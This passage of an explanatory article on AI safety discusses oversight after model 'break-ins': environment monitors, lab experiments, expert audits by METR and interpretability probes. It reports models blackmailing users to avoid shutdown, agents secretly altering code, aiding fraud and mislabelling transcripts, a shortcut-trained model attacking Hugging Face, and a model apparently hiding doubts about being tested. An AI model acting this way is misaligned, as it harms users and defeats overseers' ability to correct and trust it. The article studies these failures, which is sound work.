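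Developers have tightened their internal controls since the break-ins. In August Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro. The company now has monitors that halt a test or training run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to both poor security and misalignment. In September the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised stronger internal controls and monitoring. Customers have no way to check whether a developer keeps these promises.

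### Making hidden faults visible

People more hopeful about the demand for safety can reply that researchers can provoke a hidden fault in a laboratory, so buyers don't have to wait for a disaster to learn about it. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. A 2026 update added simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Anthropic offers these cases as early warning signs.

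Experiments can also help find the cause of a fault. Anthropic ran eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to take shortcuts carried it out in 38% of runs. This result gives developers a reason to remove flawed training tasks before those tasks produce a model that attacks anyone.

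Sceptics can object that any simulation is contrived, and sometimes they are right. Shah and Farquhar describe a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself but was actually responding to ambiguous instructions. Laboratory demonstrations have made some hidden faults easier to recognise, but there is little sign that they have led customers to refuse the models. Sales of AI kept growing after the blackmail experiments.

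Tests also depend on researchers thinking of the right situation. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one.

### Relying on expert bodies

Most buyers can't judge such experiments, but they could defer to an institute that can, much as airline passengers rely on the FAA. Outside experts have already found problems that developers missed or understated. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its testing of Mythos 5. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic had an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review a report on the risks from Anthropic's models. Both reviewers agreed with the report's estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

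METR is now investigating the four break-ins. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information. This is far more access than any customer gets, but it required Anthropic's consent.

Experts are still limited by the available tests. Shah and Farquhar write that a project to test alignment is usually either important or feasible, but seldom both. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important, but they see no practical way to build one. Developers increasingly run many different tests and judge the results as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. An outside body could make it harder for such a company to pass.

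### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might reveal what tests miss, because a model that behaves well in a test may still show signs of deception in its internal activity. Anthropic tried this on the record of Mythos 5's break-in, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool showed that patterns linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more active when the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated.

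These results fit the suspicion that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. But the first tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the findings inconclusive on their own. Anthropic still puts more trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

Inspection has had more practical success with narrower problems. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind moved most of its interpretability work away from one popular method after mostly negative results in practical tasks. The team has since helped build probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and Google now uses them to catch misuse of Gemini. Developers can check these probes against known examples of misuse, but they have no such examples for a kind of deception that nobody has yet caught.
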